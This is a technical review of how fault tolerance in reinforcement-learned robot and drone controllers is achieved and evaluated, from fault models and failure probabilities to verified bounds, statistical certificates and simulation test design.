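# Verified guarantees and simulation testing for learned controllers under actuator failure

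## What counts as failure when a learned controller loses an actuator?

A learned controller is a program that steers a machine using a rule acquired in training, whereas a conventional controller follows equations that an engineer wrote. The rule is usually a neural network, usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which a simulator runs the controller many times, a reward function scores each run, and an algorithm adjusts the network to score higher. The controller works through actuators, the parts that turn commands into force or motion, such as motors, valves and steering drives. Actuators wear, jam and break, and a controller that flies a drone well on four working motors may crash it on three.

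Engineers have two ways to argue that a machine will stay safe after an actuator fails. They can prove an upper limit on the probability of a crash in a mathematical model of the machine, or they can run the controller many times with injected faults and count the crashes. Both methods produce percentages, which can look comparable while measuring different things. The starting position may be the worst one or a typical one, and the failure counted may be a crash within seven control steps or a missed target within four hundred.

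### From command to thrust

A quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, shows the problem well because it has no spare rotor. Two rotors turn clockwise and two counterclockwise, so in hover their twisting effects on the body cancel. The drone climbs, tilts and turns only by changing its four rotor speeds. Habib, Maqsood and ud Din (2025), in *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning*, describe its state with twelve numbers: three velocities, three rates of rotation, three angles of orientation and three coordinates of position. A command is four numbers, one speed per rotor.

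In flight, these quantities form a loop. Sensors measure the state, and the policy, the rule that maps the measured state to a command, returns four rotor speeds. The motors turn the propellers, whose thrust moves the drone, and the sensors measure the new state. Control engineers call the thing that moves (here the drone's body and the air around it) the plant. The quadcopter that Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) built for *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* uses a conventional controller and runs this loop 200 times a second.

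Even a healthy motor lags behind its command. In Zhou and colleagues' equations, the thrust T of a rotor changes at the rate (u − T)/σ, where u is the commanded thrust and σ is a time constant that they take from measurements. This lag belongs in the plant model, the equations or simulator that describe how the machine moves. An actuator fault is a departure from the command beyond this normal lag.

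When a four-rotor drone loses a propeller, the side without thrust drops and the drone starts to topple. It also begins to spin, because the twisting effects of the other three rotors no longer cancel. A common remedy, which Sun, Baert and colleagues (2020) adopt in *Upset Recovery Control for Quadrotors Subjected to a Complete Rotor Failure*, gives up control of the spin and uses the remaining rotors to hold height and position. This can keep the badly damaged drone flying while it spins. In a simulation by Zhou and colleagues, the drone took nearly 3 seconds to steady its roll and pitch, and it kept spinning at 11 radians per second, a little under two turns per second. *Autonomous Quadrotor Flight despite Rotor Failure with Onboard Vision Sensors* (2021) reports a spin of more than 20 radians per second, or over three turns per second.

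### Types of actuator fault

Five faults cover most of what researchers model. In the table, u is the command.

| Fault | What the actuator delivers | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Lost command | nothing new for one control step | transient |
| Repeated command | u twice within one control step | transient |
| Partial loss of effectiveness | (1 − d)·u, with d between 0 and 1 | usually lasting |
| Stuck | a constant, whatever u is | lasting |
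| Dead | zero | lasting |

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020), which studies how to prove properties of neural controllers, includes the two transient faults. At each step, a command is lost, or runs twice, with a fixed probability p, independently of earlier steps. As a simplification, the model leaves the state unchanged when a command is lost. A real quadcopter whose motors miss a command keeps falling or drifting.

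Lasting faults begin at some moment and stay. Stolte (2021), in *Actuator Fault-Tolerant Vehicle Motion Control*, surveyed 172 publications on road vehicles with faulty drives, brakes, steering or tyres, and found that one equation covers many of the fault models in them: the delivered input equals ε·u plus an offset. A stuck actuator has ε = 0 and a constant offset; a dead one has zero for both. With no offset and ε somewhere between 0 and 1, the equation describes partial loss of effectiveness, which in terms of the lost share d = 1 − ε reads

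u_actual = (1 − d) · u_command.

If d = 0.2 and the policy commands 10,000 revolutions per minute, the rotor turns at 8,000. Thrust grows with the square of rotor speed, so the rotor delivers 0.8² = 0.64 of the intended thrust, a loss of 36%. *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation* (2025) applies the factor to speed, and this is the most severe fault it considers. If u stood for thrust instead, the same d would mean a loss of 20%. On a 1.15 kg drone, the weight of Zhou and colleagues' machine, each rotor carries about 2.8 newtons in hover, and the faulty one would drop to 1.8. The policy can make up the difference by commanding 12,500 revolutions per minute, if the motor can still go that fast.

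*Reinforcement Learning with Formal Performance Metrics for Quadcopter Attitude Control* (2021) models partial motor failure as a cap on maximum power, at 0.8 to 1 times the normal limit. Under a cap of 0.8, a motor commanded to half power still delivers half, whereas scaling its output by 0.8 would reduce it to 0.4. The capped fault therefore shows up in hard manoeuvres that demand more power than the cap allows, but not in a gentle hover.

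"Stuck" also has more than one meaning, so two papers that report results for stuck actuators may have tested different faults. Stolte uses the word when the command no longer has any effect. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez (2026), in *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL*, call a thruster stuck-on when a jammed valve adds a constant push to whatever the policy commands, so the command still works.

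Dividing faults into transient ones, which are drawn anew at every time step, and permanent ones also leaves out intermittent faults, such as a motor with a loose connection that cuts in and out for seconds at a time. Stolte found that time-varying faults are rare in the literature.

### When a fault becomes a system failure

The International Federation of Automatic Control's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some property of a system, and a failure as a permanent interruption of the system's ability to perform a required function. By these definitions, a dead motor on a drone is a failure of the motor but only a fault in the drone, because the drone may keep flying. To avoid confusing the two levels, "actuator fault" here means anything wrong with the actuator, and "system failure" means that the whole machine enters a state defined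 as unsafe, such as a crash.

Sun and colleagues showed in simulation that the same actuator fault can end in a crash or a recovery depending on the controller, though they tested conventional controllers, not learned ones. In all 600 flights, the quadcopter had one rotor completely dead and started 50 metres up, moving forward. Each controller was tested from 200 random orientations and rates of rotation. An earlier controller crashed 67 times, a version of their own controller crashed 4 times, and their final version recovered every time.

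They then threw a real drone with a rotor removed into the air, and it recovered in 46 of 65 throws. It fell short of the perfect simulated record partly because the laboratory had about 6 metres of usable height, and a drone that starts upside down and tumbling needs about 10 to recover. The timing of the fault matters for a similar reason. One of the systems that Zhou and colleagues compared in simulation, which had a slower fault detector, succeeded in 14 of 20 flights when a motor stopped in mid-air but crashed when taking off with a stopped motor.

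### The failure probability and what it depends on

The failure probability is the probability that the machine enters an unsafe state within a stated time. It has a definite value only once five things are fixed:

- the policy;
- the plant model;
- the fault model, meaning which faults can occur, how likely each is, when it begins and how long it lasts;
- the starting states;
- the horizon, the number of control steps or the time over which system failures count.

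For faults drawn afresh at each step, Bacci and Parker write the definition as a recursion. Let p_k(s) be the probability of system failure within k steps from state s. If s is already unsafe, p_k(s) = 1. If s is safe and no steps remain, it is 0. Otherwise

p_k(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · p_{k−1}(s′),

where the sum runs over the states s′ that can come next and P(s, s′) is the probability of moving there. The policy, the plant model and the fault model are all inside P: the policy picks the command, the fault model says what may become of it, and the plant model says where the machine then goes.

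A failure probability is close to meaningless without its horizon, as an invented case shows. Suppose that each command repeats with probability 0.2 and that the drone topples exactly when two commands in a row repeat. The failure probability is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, within two steps and about 19% within seven. Within 200 steps, which is one second at the speed of the loop above, it is about 99.9%.

The success rate depends just as much on the fault model. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez tested one trained policy on a simulated floating robot with eight thrusters, four of them faulty. The robot reached its goal in 96.2% of runs when the four thrusters were partly degraded, 72.7% when they were stuck on, and 52.2% when they were dead. With a mixture of the three faults, it reached the goal in 70.2% of runs when the faults were present from the start and 64.7% when they began a quarter of the way through.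 A claim that this policy tolerates four thruster faults would therefore be incomplete without the type and timing of the faults.

Starting states need the most care, because there are usually many of them and their failure probabilities have to be combined. One option is to take the worst case, which is the highest failure probability from any starting state in a given set. Another is to average over a probability distribution of starting states. The average over the same set can't exceed the worst case and may be far lower.

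Sun and colleagues' simulation shows how far apart the average and worst-case failure probabilities can be. The drone crashed in 67 of 200 flights, which gives an estimated average of about one third when every starting orientation is equally likely. But the crashes cluster among starts in which the rotors push the drone towards the ground. If chance enters the simulation only through the start (and the paper describes no other source), each start either always leads to a crash or never does, so the worst-case failure probability is 1. The average depends on the distribution of starts. It would be well below a third for an operator whose drone is nearly always upright when a rotor fails, and might be higher for one who flies aerobatics. A proved limit on the worst case holds for both operators, as long as their starts lie within the set it covers.

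The failure rate in service is a third quantity, measured in system failures per operating hour of the real machine in its real use. IFAC gives it as the reciprocal of the mean time between failures. Converting a failure probability into this rate requires knowing how often the conditions it assumes occur. Sun and colleagues' figure of one third, for example, assumes that a rotor has already failed and that the drone is at a random angle. How many flying hours pass before that happens depends on the motors, propellers and pilots. Zhou and colleagues name overheating as the typical cause of motor failure and impacts or material fatigue as the usual causes of propeller failure, all of which depend on how people use the drone.

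### Proofs, certificates and tests

A verified bound is an upper limit on the failure probability, proved for the model without sampling. Bacci and Parker computed such bounds for neural controllers on two standard test problems, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a moving cart, where each command had a 0.2 probability of being repeated. They divided the possible states into boxes and built a finite model of the boxes, called an abstraction, which includes every behaviour of the original. The highest failure probability from a box in the abstraction is an upper bound for every start in that box, including starts nobody would have thought to try. For part of the pendulum's starting region, the bound is zero. Elsewhere, the true probability may be well below the bound, because the abstraction also includes behaviour that the original cannot produce. The bounds cover seven steps, which would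 last 0.035 seconds at 200 steps a second.

A statistical certificate uses sampled runs to establish, with confidence at least 1 − δ, that the failure probability is at most ε. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, obtain one by drawing random scenarios, each a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, and simulating the policy in each until they find a violation or have enough runs without one. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, a policy that fails in more than 1% of scenarios would pass at most 5% of the time. The guarantee is rigorous, but it covers an average over the chosen distribution, so the machine could still fail every time from a small cluster of starts. A verified worst-case bound would rule this out. The paper nevertheless calls its policies "formally verified" and says that its controller for a simulated walking figure guarantees no fall from any initial state, which is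 more than a certificate with ε above zero can support. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) uses the more accurate term "statistical certificate" for the same kind of result on a pole-balancing cart and a quadcopter. Its disturbances can include actuator faults, and its starts are drawn uniformly from a region of states.

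Most published evidence on learned controllers with faulty actuators consists of plain test results, which are counts of outcomes with no stated confidence. For example, Castan and Olivarez-Mendez report a 70.2% success rate from 5,120 simulated runs per condition. A run counts as a success only if the robot comes within 5 centimetres of its target and stays there for 50 consecutive steps. A robot that settled harmlessly 6 centimetres away would count as a failure, so the remaining 29.8% is not an estimate of crash probability. Sample sizes also vary widely. Zhou and colleagues report a 100% success rate for their system when a motor stops in flight, based on 20 simulated flights.

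## How are learned policies made fault-tolerant, and how are they tested?

Reinforcement learning fits a policy to the situations in its simulator. If every simulated motor always works, the policy is never rewarded for coping with a failed one. Engineers can simulate faults during training, or add a component that estimates or detects faults while the machine runs. Many recent systems do both, so the designs below overlap.

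### Training one policy over random faults

The simplest design trains the network on random faults and needs no extra component. At the start of each simulated run, the training program randomly chooses which actuator is faulty, how severe the fault is and, in some studies, when it occurs. Training is otherwise unchanged, so the network learns to score well on average across these faults.

In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) trained a policy this way for Kyon, a 68 kg four-legged robot with twelve motorised joints. In each training run of up to 20 seconds, the program picks one joint and one moment uniformly at random, and from that moment multiplies the joint's torque (its turning force) by a factor below one. A completely limp joint is hard to cope with at first, so the difficulty increases gradually, which researchers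 call a curriculum. Each joint's factor starts at 0.25 and drops by 0.0125 each time the robot, with that joint weakened, follows its speed commands well enough and doesn't fall. After 20 such successes, the joint delivers no torque.

Gravina and colleagues also exclude the faulty leg from the reward term for stepping in rhythm, so the policy can learn a different way to use that leg. The robot often switches to walking on three legs when a knee fails, but can keep using the leg for balance when a hip joint fails.

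For their floating robot, Castan and Olivarez-Mendez randomly choose how many thrusters are faulty, then whether each faulty one is degraded, dead or stuck on. They also randomize the strength of degraded thrusters and the thrust of stuck-on ones. The maximum number of faulty thrusters rises from zero to four over the first 50 million of about 500 million simulated steps. After that, every number from zero to four is equally likely, so four runs in five contain at least one fault. Faults are more frequent than on any real robot because they are meant to give the policy practice, so average performance over this distribution does not predict performance in service.

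Researchers also choose which faults can be sampled. Early studies of legged robots often covered only a few, according to *FT-WBC* (2026), a paper on legged robots that carry an arm. Later work varied the joint, severity and type of fault, but still within a list fixed in advance.

### Giving the fault information to the critic

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train two networks at once. The actor is the policy, and the critic predicts how much reward the rest of the run will bring. The algorithm makes commands more likely if they bring more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely if they bring less. Only the actor runs on the finished machine.

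The critic is used only in simulation, so it can use information that no sensor on the machine supplies, such as the exact condition of every thruster. Engineers call this a privileged critic. An invented example shows why it helps. Suppose that a run typically scores 100 points with healthy thrusters and 40 with four faulty ones, and that both kinds are equally common. A critic without fault information predicts about 70 for either. If the actor finds a good way to reach the goal with four faulty thrusters and scores 50, the algorithm treats the result as worse than expected and makes those commands less likely. A privileged critic predicts 40, so the same commands become more likely. Errors like the first one partly cancel over many runs, so Castan and Olivarez-Mendez describe the benefit as less noise in the training signal.

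Their study compares several policies on the same task, with four thrusters faulty from the start and the three fault types mixed:

| Policy | Which network receives the true fault state | Memory in the actor | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | actor and critic | yes | 82.4% |
| Main policy | critic only | yes | 70.2% |
| Memoryless variant | critic only | no | 66.4% |
| Four recurrent variants | neither | yes | 1.9% to 4.0% |
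| Baseline | neither | no | 4.8% |

The oracle is a benchmark, since no real robot of this kind could measure its own faults perfectly. The main policy closes 84% of the gap between the baseline and the oracle. Each rate is a mean over three separately trained copies of the policy. The 5,120 test episodes per condition come from 512 parallel simulations, each run ten times.

The baseline is harder to interpret because the paper contradicts itself about how it was trained. In the methods, Castan and Olivarez-Mendez describe training the baseline without faults. In discussing the results, they cite its 4.8% as evidence that training on faults is not enough without a privileged critic, which would follow only if the baseline had trained on faults. If it hadn't, the jump from 4.8% to 66.4% reflects both the addition of faults in training and the addition of the critic.

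The recurrent variants, which carry a memory from one step to the next, fill part of this gap. They trained on the same faults with an ordinary critic and still failed almost every time. But their results varied by more than 13 percentage points with just one faulty thruster, so the training itself may have gone badly. The study doesn't clearly include a memoryless actor trained on the faults with an ordinary critic. The privileged critic probably matters a great deal, but the study doesn't isolate how much.

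With a single faulty thruster, every policy with a privileged critic succeeded in 100% of runs. The main policy did so at each of seven severities for degraded and stuck-on thrusters. The robot's redundancy makes these results less surprising, since eight thrusters and a reaction wheel (a spinning mass that turns the robot) are plenty for moving in a plane and give it a much larger margin than a quadcopter has.

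With four dead thrusters, even the oracle reached only 80.1%, perhaps because some combinations leave the robot no good way to push in the direction it needs. The main policy was 27.9 points below the oracle with four dead thrusters but only 2.6 points below it with four degraded ones, so information about the fault helps more when the thrusters are dead.

One result suggests that the main policy doesn't identify faults. Faults that began mid-run lowered the policy's performance by 5.5 points. They lowered the memoryless variant's by 5.4, even though that variant can't compare the robot's motion before and after a fault. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez conclude that training mostly taught the policy to give commands that work passably whether or not a thruster is faulty.

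### Estimating the fault and adapting

Alternatively, the controller can estimate the fault from the machine's own motion and adjust its commands accordingly. The estimate can be an abstract code that only the policy uses or a physical quantity that an engineer could read.

Gravina and colleagues train with a privileged critic that sees the full simulator state, including which joint is dead. Part of the critic compresses this state into an abstract code of 32 numbers. Part of the actor learns to reproduce the code from the robot's ordinary sensor readings, and the training penalises any difference between the two versions. On the real robot, the actor uses its own reconstruction.

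The actor receives the last three sets of readings, 20 milliseconds apart. In a separate test of one, two, three, five and seven sets, going from one set to two gave most of the benefit. This makes sense for a limp joint, because the readings include the gap between the commanded and actual joint angles, and two sets are enough to show whether a joint responded to its command.

For quadcopters, *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation* applies the same idea with a transformer, a network that processes a sequence of readings as a whole. In simulated flights with partial loss of actuator effectiveness, the controller had a 95% success rate, compared with 86% for existing adaptation methods, and a typical position error of 12.9 centimetres, compared with 15.3.

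Giving a policy a readable estimate of actuator condition can reduce its performance. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez trained a network to estimate each thruster's condition explicitly from the last 32 observations, and the policy that used this estimate had a success rate about 11 percentage points lower than their main policy's. They also suspect that a stuck-on thruster may be impossible to identify from motion alone, because its constant push doesn't depend on the command. They suggest that the robot may have to make deliberate test movements.

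Wafi (2026), in *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation*, estimates faults with a conventional algorithm, called an observer, and uses reinforcement learning only for the controller. The observer relies on a simplified plant model of a quadcopter near hover,

x_{k+1} = A·x_k + B·(u_k + f_k),

where x is the state, u the command, f the unknown actuator fault, and A and B are fixed matrices. At every step the observer does three things:

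1. It predicts the drone's height and three orientation angles from the model.
2. It compares the prediction with the measurements and corrects its estimate of the state.
3. It adds a fixed multiple of the remaining error to its running estimate of the fault.

A persistent fault keeps producing errors in the same direction, so the fault estimate grows until it accounts for them. The controller then subtracts this estimate from its command.

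Wafi proves a bound on the error of the estimate. With no outside disturbance, the error after k steps is at most

M·ρ^k·(initial error) + M·δ/(1 − ρ),

where δ is the most that the fault can change in one step, and M ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 are constants that depend on the model and the observer's settings. The first term dies away. If the fault is constant, δ is zero and the estimate converges to the truth. If the fault drifts, the estimate lags behind it by an amount that stays bounded, and halving the speed of the drift halves this bound. With M = 1 and ρ = 0.75, for example, the error would settle to at most four times the fault's largest change per step. Wind and other bounded disturbances add a further term of the same kind.

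This proof covers the estimator in a simplified model near hover. It includes no learned policy and gives no crash probability. The model also places faults on the drone's total thrust and three turning torques, whereas a real fault would occur in a rotor. A dead rotor disturbs all four at once and reduces the drone's ability to produce them. Subtracting a fault estimate from the command can't restore the lost thrust. The method also needs at least as many measured quantities as unknown faults, so with height and three angles, the observer can separate at most four faults.

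Wafi trained the policy for 51 fault-free episodes on yaw alone, the drone's rotation about its vertical axis, and then applied it to roll and pitch as well, though other passages of the paper assign roll and pitch to a conventional controller. The combined system flew three simulated scenarios. In one, four actuator faults began together at 50 seconds, with an effectiveness factor of 0.5 and constant offsets. In another, four faults began 10 seconds apart. The third had two actuator faults followed by two sensor faults. Wafi reports that the drone kept tracking its target path in all three, and supports this with plots of the flights but gives no success rate.

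None of these scenarios tests the policy on time-varying faults, the kind named in the paper's title. Wafi simulated two actuator faults that varied as sine waves under bounded disturbances, but tested only the observer on them. The observer's estimates followed the faults closely, but how the policy would fly with such estimates remains an open question.

### Detecting the fault and switching controllers

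A single policy for all faults is a compromise, because a gait that works well on three legs works poorly on four. The alternative is to train a separate policy for each fault and switch to it when that fault occurs.

*Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (Turrisi, Pali and colleagues, 2026) presents a fault-tolerant controller for the Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot. A fault-detection network reads a short history of sensor data and assigns a probability to each of four conditions: no fault, a failed front leg, a failed hind leg, and two failed hind legs. The controller then activates the matching expert, a small network trained only on that condition.

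Turrisi and colleagues compared the experts with a single network of similar size on 8,192 simulated robots. The two did about equally well on healthy robots. The experts earned more reward with one failed leg and far more with both hind legs failed, when the robot has to drag its body along the ground. Their smallest experts roughly matched the largest single network.

Training specialised experts takes more data because each expert learns only from the robots that have its fault. The team ran more than 16,384 simulations in parallel to give each expert about 4,096, and a longer list of faults would need more. The system also depends on the detector, and the paper doesn't report how often it picks the wrong expert or how long it takes. A wrong choice could be dangerous, since a robot that switches to a three-legged gait for the wrong leg would lift a good leg and put its weight on the bad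 one. The reward totals for the whole system don't separate such cases from ordinary stumbles.

The quadcopter controllers of Habib and colleagues handle only one fault, a propeller that is dead from the start of every flight. Their only task is to hold height with the other three. To serve as a backup on a real drone, they would need a separate detector to identify the failure and activate them.

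Habib and colleagues built two versions. One, which they call dynamic programming, is a search with no neural network. At each step it tries the possible rotor speeds in the plant model and keeps the ones that score best. At first the drone spun ever faster and couldn't hold its height, so they gave the search two goals. Below a spin of 10 radians per second, it seeks the target height. Above that, it cuts the two main lifting rotors and runs the rotor opposite the dead one at full speed to slow the spin. The drone sinks while this happens, then climbs back. In simulation it hovered for 50 minutes according to the paper's results section, but for up to 10 minutes according to the conclusion.

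The other version is a neural policy trained over about 130,000 simulated flights, each capped at 170 seconds. The published flight lasted the full 170 seconds, but it was the highest-scoring of those training flights, so it shows that the policy can hover on three rotors but not how often it does.

Habib and colleagues then tried five disturbed starts: three with a speed of 5 metres per second along one of the three axes, and two with a tilt of 0.35 radians (20 degrees) in either roll or pitch. The drone began at 100 metres and stayed between 90 and 102 metres every time. In the text, all five are tests of the search, but the accompanying table lists two of them under the neural policy. All the flights are simulated, and the equations leave out air resistance on the body and motor lag. The search depends on switching a rotor to full speed and off again within a few time steps, so it may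 be especially exposed to the simulation-to-reality gap.

A detector can inform the route planner as well as the controller. Zhou and colleagues do this on a quadcopter with conventional control, so the drone chooses paths that it can still fly. They demonstrated the system with failed rotors in cluttered rooms and unfamiliar forests.

### Fault injection on real machines

All of these tests use fault injection, the deliberate triggering of a fault at a chosen moment. In simulation, this takes one line of code between the policy's command and the plant model. On hardware, engineers can use software to scale or block the command before it reaches the motor, or they can physically damage the machine.

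Gravina and colleagues induced faults in software on the real Kyon robot, scaling the torque command exactly as in training so that a joint lost all its torque while the robot was walking. Software faults are inexpensive and repeatable, and the operator can switch them off before the robot falls. However, they omit some effects of real failures. A broken propeller shakes the whole drone, and a broken gear may lock a joint that a software fault leaves free to swing.

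Before the hardware test, the team ran 1,024 simulated robots for each trained policy on the stepped terrain from training. Every robot lost power in a random joint 5 seconds into a 25-second run, and knee faults were generally the hardest to handle. The team then tested the policy in a different simulator, using the robot's real communication software, and it handled unfamiliar stairs and slopes of up to 13 degrees. The physical robot could not map the ground, so it walked only on a flat floor, where it kept walking after a fault in its rear left knee. The paper does not report the number of hardware trials or a success rate.

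The hardware evidence from Turrisi and colleagues is a single sequence. Their Go2 crossed rocky ground with all legs working. The operators then disabled both hind legs, and the robot dragged itself back to the start over flat ground with its front legs. Finally, they restored the hind legs, disabled the left one and steered the robot across the rocks again on three legs. This shows that the behaviours work outside the simulator, but one sequence isn't enough to establish how reliable they are.

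A success rate without the number of trials doesn't help much either. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez cite a learned controller that brought damaged underwater robots to the surface in 85.7% of real tests. That figure could mean six successes in seven attempts or 600 in 700.

van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2026), in *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*, worked with physically damaged drones. They show that general indicators of resilience can detect growing instability in a damaged drone and warn of it in flight. The idea comes from ecology, as UNIAN's *Вчені навчили дрони передбачати збої* explains, where a system close to a tipping point takes longer to recover from small disturbances. RBC-Ukraine went further and described an algorithm that changes the drone's controls in mid-air to compensate for the damage. The paper's abstract presents the method as a warning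 signal that suits many kinds of controlled system, and neither the abstract nor the press reports identify the drones' controller as a learned one. So the study bears on how to detect damage, and it would be a mistake to count it as a hardware test of a fault-tolerant policy.

### What the tests varied

The five most fully described studies of learned control measure success differently, so their methods cannot be ranked from these results. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez count arrivals at a target, Turrisi and colleagues add up reward, Gravina and colleagues record survival time and how well the robot follows its commands, and the two quadcopter studies plot flights.

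The five papers also give no confidence interval for the probability that the machine fails. Gravina and colleagues plot 95% intervals around the average training reward of five training runs, and Castan and Olivarez-Mendez give standard deviations over three. Both describe how much the result changes when training is repeated, not how precisely the test runs estimate one policy's failure probability.

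| | Castan and Olivarez-Mendez | Habib and colleagues | Wafi | Gravina and colleagues | Turrisi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | floating robot, 8 thrusters | quadcopter | quadcopter | four-legged robot, 68 kg | four-legged robot, Go2 |
| Fault type | degraded, dead or stuck-on thruster | dead propeller | reduced effectiveness, offsets, sensor faults | loss of power in a joint | disabled legs |
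| Severity | varied at random | fixed, total | one setting per scenario | total in the hardware test | total |
| Onset | start, or step 100 of 400 | start | from 50 s, together or in sequence | 5 s into the run | between stages of the hardware test |
| Simultaneous faults | 0 to 4 | 1 | up to 4 | 1 | up to 2 legs |
| Starting state | random, within 3 m of the goal | hover and 5 disturbed starts | no variation reported | random places on the training terrain | no details reported |
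| Test runs | 5,120 per condition | one reported per disturbed start | 3 scenarios | 1,024 per trained policy | 8,192 simulated robots |
| Hardware | none | none | none | yes, number of trials not given | one sequence |
| Confidence interval | no, standard deviation over 3 trainings | no | no | for training reward only | no |

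## What does a set of simulated runs establish?

A reader can calculate an upper limit on a policy's failure probability, with a stated confidence, from the number of runs and the number that ended in a crash. The limit holds if the runs are independent and each draws its start and faults at random from the distribution of interest. None of the five studies compared above reports such a limit, although calculating it takes only a line or two of arithmetic.

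### When no run fails

Suppose that a policy fails with probability p in each run. The chance that it completes n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p is above some limit ε, this chance is below (1 − ε)^n. So if engineers choose n large enough that

(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ,

a policy worse than ε will pass the test with probability at most δ. This is why n clean runs support the statement "the failure probability is at most ε" with confidence 1 − δ. Solving for n gives

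n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = δ = 1%, the right-hand side is 4.605/0.01005, or 458.2, so the test needs 459 runs. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, derive the same minimum. Tightening the limit costs far more runs than raising the confidence:

| Limit on the failure probability | Clean runs for 95% confidence | for 99% | for 99.9% |
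|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 66 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

By the rule of three, n runs without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure probability at 95% confidence. This follows because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε when ε is small. Zhou and colleagues' drone survived a stopped motor in all 20 simulated flights, which gives a limit of about 3/20, or 15%. The exact formula gives 13.9%, so the result is compatible with a crash in one of every eight flights.

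The 99% describes the test, not the particular policy that passed it. Of all policies with a failure probability above 1%, at most one in a hundred passes the test. The probability that this policy's failure probability is below 1% also depends on how good the candidates were to begin with. If engineers had considered every value of p equally likely beforehand, 459 runs without a failure would put that probability at 99% too. If their training method nearly always produces bad policies, a pass is more likely to be luck.

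The zero-failure test also rejects many good policies. One with a failure probability of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, still has a 37% chance of failing at least once in 459 runs. A single crash is a reason to withhold the certificate, but it doesn't show that the failure probability is above 1%.

### When some runs fail

If k of the n runs fail, the upper limit is the largest failure probability q at which k or fewer failures would still occur with probability at least δ:

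upper limit = max { q : P(at most k failures in n runs, given q) ≥ δ }.

This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, which reduces to the formula above when k = 0. Vincent and colleagues note that no method without extra randomization can improve on it. Many popular approximations can't guarantee their stated confidence. The most familiar one, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error, gives an interval of zero width when no run fails.

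One version of Sun and colleagues' conventional controller crashed in 4 of 200 simulated flights, or 2%. The exact one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its crash rate is 4.5%, and the two-sided 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%. The final version crashed in none of its 200 flights, which gives a one-sided upper limit of 1.5%.

Engineers who expect an occasional failure can plan a test that allows one, which needs 662 runs instead of 459 for the same 1% limit at 99% confidence. They have to choose this test in advance, because someone who plans 459 runs, sees one crash and then extends the test to 662 gives the policy two chances to pass. For a policy with a failure probability of exactly 1%, this raises the chance of a wrong pass from 1% to about 1.6%.

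### Searching and certifying in one loop

Computer scientists call this kind of check statistical model checking when the property is precisely defined and a rule decides how many runs are enough. Ordinary model checking explores every state a model can reach. Legay (*Distributed Parametric and Statistical Model Checking*, 2011) reports that this approach has handled systems with more than 10^20 states, but argues that system designs have outgrown it. He describes the statistical version as a compromise between testing and formal verification that needs much less time and memory than exhaustive checking but can't guarantee a correct answer.

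SMC-ES, the method that Curcio and colleagues published in July 2026, builds the check into training:

1. Draw a set of scenarios, each a start and a sequence of disturbances, and keep the most representative ones for training.
2. Search for a policy that violates no safety constraint in the training scenarios and whose lowest reward among them is as high as possible.
3. Draw fresh scenarios and simulate the policy in each. A scenario is a counterexample if the policy violates a constraint or earns less than its lowest training reward, after a small tolerance.
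4. Add any counterexamples to the training scenarios and return to step 2. If there are none, stop and issue the certificate.

The search in step 2 uses an evolution strategy instead of reinforcement learning. The program makes random changes to all the network's parameters at once, creates a second network with the opposite changes, and simulates both. It repeats this for many random changes, then shifts the parameters towards the changes that did better. To save time, it simulates the changed networks only in the training scenarios where the current policy does worst. The loop might never end, because new counterexamples could keep turning up, so the program also stops when it exhausts its computing budget.

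Curcio and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking, hopping and swimming bodies, with ε = δ = 1%. They also ran the safety part of the check on 25 reinforcement-learning policies from RL Baselines3 Zoo, a public collection. The six that passed were four policies for a one-legged hopper, one for a two-legged walker and one for a four-legged "ant". All four policies for Humanoid, a simulated human figure, failed. The check rejects a policy after a single failure, so the 19 rejections don't prove that those policies fail more than 1% of the time. If the check used exactly 1,000 runs, a policy with a 0.1% chance of failing each run would pass only 37% of the time.

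Their Humanoid policy has a certified reward of at least 12,240, whereas the best competing method in their comparison averages 11,888. On the ant, the certified reward is 6,505 and the best competitor's average is 10,133. A certified minimum is harder to achieve than an average, so the Humanoid result is impressive, but the ant result shows that a certified policy can have a much slower or less efficient gait.

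The Humanoid computation would have taken about 10,911 hours on a single processor. The team ran it on up to 1,000 processors and finished in 16.6 hours. Four reinforcement-learning methods took between 5 and 20 hours on one graphics processor. Most of the difference probably comes from the search, since evolution strategies need far more simulations than reinforcement learning. Checking a finished policy takes on the order of a thousand runs, and an engineer could do that for a policy trained by any method.

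The experiments provide little evidence about actuator faults. In a separate set of runs, Curcio and colleagues added Gaussian noise to each command, with a standard deviation of 1% of the actuator's range, and changed each sensor reading by a similar random percentage. All the resulting policies passed the check. But this noise averages out over many steps, whereas the effect of a dead motor persists. The paper's definition of robustness includes actuator faults, yet no experiment includes a lost, stuck or weakened actuator.

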